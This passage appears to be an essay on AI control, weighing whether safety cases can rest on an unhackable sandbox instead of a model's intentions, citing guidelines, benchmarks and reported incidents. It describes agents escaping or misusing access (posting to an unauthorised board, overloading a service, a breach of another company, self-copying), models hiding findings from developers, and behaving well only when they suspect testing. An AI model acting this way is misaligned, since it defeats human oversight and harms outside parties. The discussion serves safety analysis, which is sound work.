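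This division is reasonable, but the safety argument relies most on the host when the least is known about the agent. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* explains that models in development may not have finished their safety training. If such a model is hostile, alignment offers no protection, and the developers have to rely on containment and on noticing an escape in time.

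The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, calls the September guidelines a good list and thinks that fully adopting them would put the industry far ahead of its current practice. He doesn't think they would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI, and he worries about the habit of listing risks one by one. He would also count an attempt to misbehave as an incident even if a barrier stopped it. This is well justified in a layered argument, because a blocked escape shows that the host held but also that the agent was willing to try. The developers can then no longer count the agent's good intentions as a protection.

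By December, OpenAI was proposing that companies demonstrate adequate safeguards before their models pass each agreed capability limit. For the first limit, it wanted the criteria to focus on whether people can monitor what a model is doing. The proposal doesn't specify who would enforce the limits. It also shows that the company now looks first to monitoring for reassurance, since a model can be well contained and still impossible to understand.

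### Reasons to keep the assumption

People can test a host far more directly than an agent's intentions. Each attempt in UK AISI's container benchmark has a clear result, but tests of intentions, such as Anthropic's Siren, can leave it unclear whether a model behaved well only because it suspected it was being tested.

Containment also doesn't require working out the agent's motives. Moon and Varshney observe that methods which change the model itself depend on properties of its learned behaviour that nobody can verify.

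Only a proof that the host is secure fully avoids relying on an AI's motives. An AI that developers use to attack the host may hold back or hide what it finds. Human attackers avoid this problem but may be less skilled than the agent. Attack tests are therefore much better at showing that a host is weak than at showing that it is strong.

### Reasons not to rely on it alone

A broken host can look the same as a working one. Green notes that an OpenAI team saw an agent posting on the unauthorised message board in late May and did nothing. The company acted only about five weeks later, after the agents overloaded its service in early July. An agent that wanted to stay hidden would have avoided overloading the service. A safety case that relies on the host alone has no other protection during a delay like this, and the developers may count the lack of visible problems as evidence that the host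 is secure.

Some failures also can't be undone. Developers can repair the host and repeat a test if an agent corrupts the result, but repairing the host won't bring back an agent that has copied itself to computers they don't control. If they plan 100,000 runs, each with a 1 in 10,000 risk of such an escape, they should worry less about the expected total of ten escapes than about the first, which comes after about 10,000 runs on average.

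How much risk is acceptable depends on whether the possible damage has a limit. In a post that Zvi quotes, Sean Heelan complains that OpenAI assumes its training must go ahead and merely tries to minimise incidents. He thinks the company should start from a guarantee that it won't interfere with other people's systems. Zvi would accept some interference if the possible damage were well within OpenAI's means and the company paid for it, but he considers unlimited damage a very different situation.

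Trust in a host can also change what people run on it. In *OpenAI’s breach of Hugging Face shows AI is getting too hard*, the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson reports that an executive developing self-improving AI had recently reassured her that the work took place in a sandbox. She objects that a sandbox is software, written by people and sometimes by AI, and that the models inside are getting better at finding its flaws. Anthropic's engineers now routinely give Claude access they would once have refused. The company reasons that not using capable agents now means giving up substantial benefits, which favors adopting them as long as its products can be made safe.

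The expected harm from an agent is the probability that it escapes its host multiplied by the damage it would then do. If the host is assumed to be unhackable, that probability is zero, and so is the expected harm, however dangerous the agent is. The assumption therefore justifies running a hostile superintelligence as readily as a chess program. If the chance of escape is even 1 per cent, an escaped chess program would still do almost no harm, but running the superintelligence would mean accepting a 1 in 100 chance of a catastrophe.
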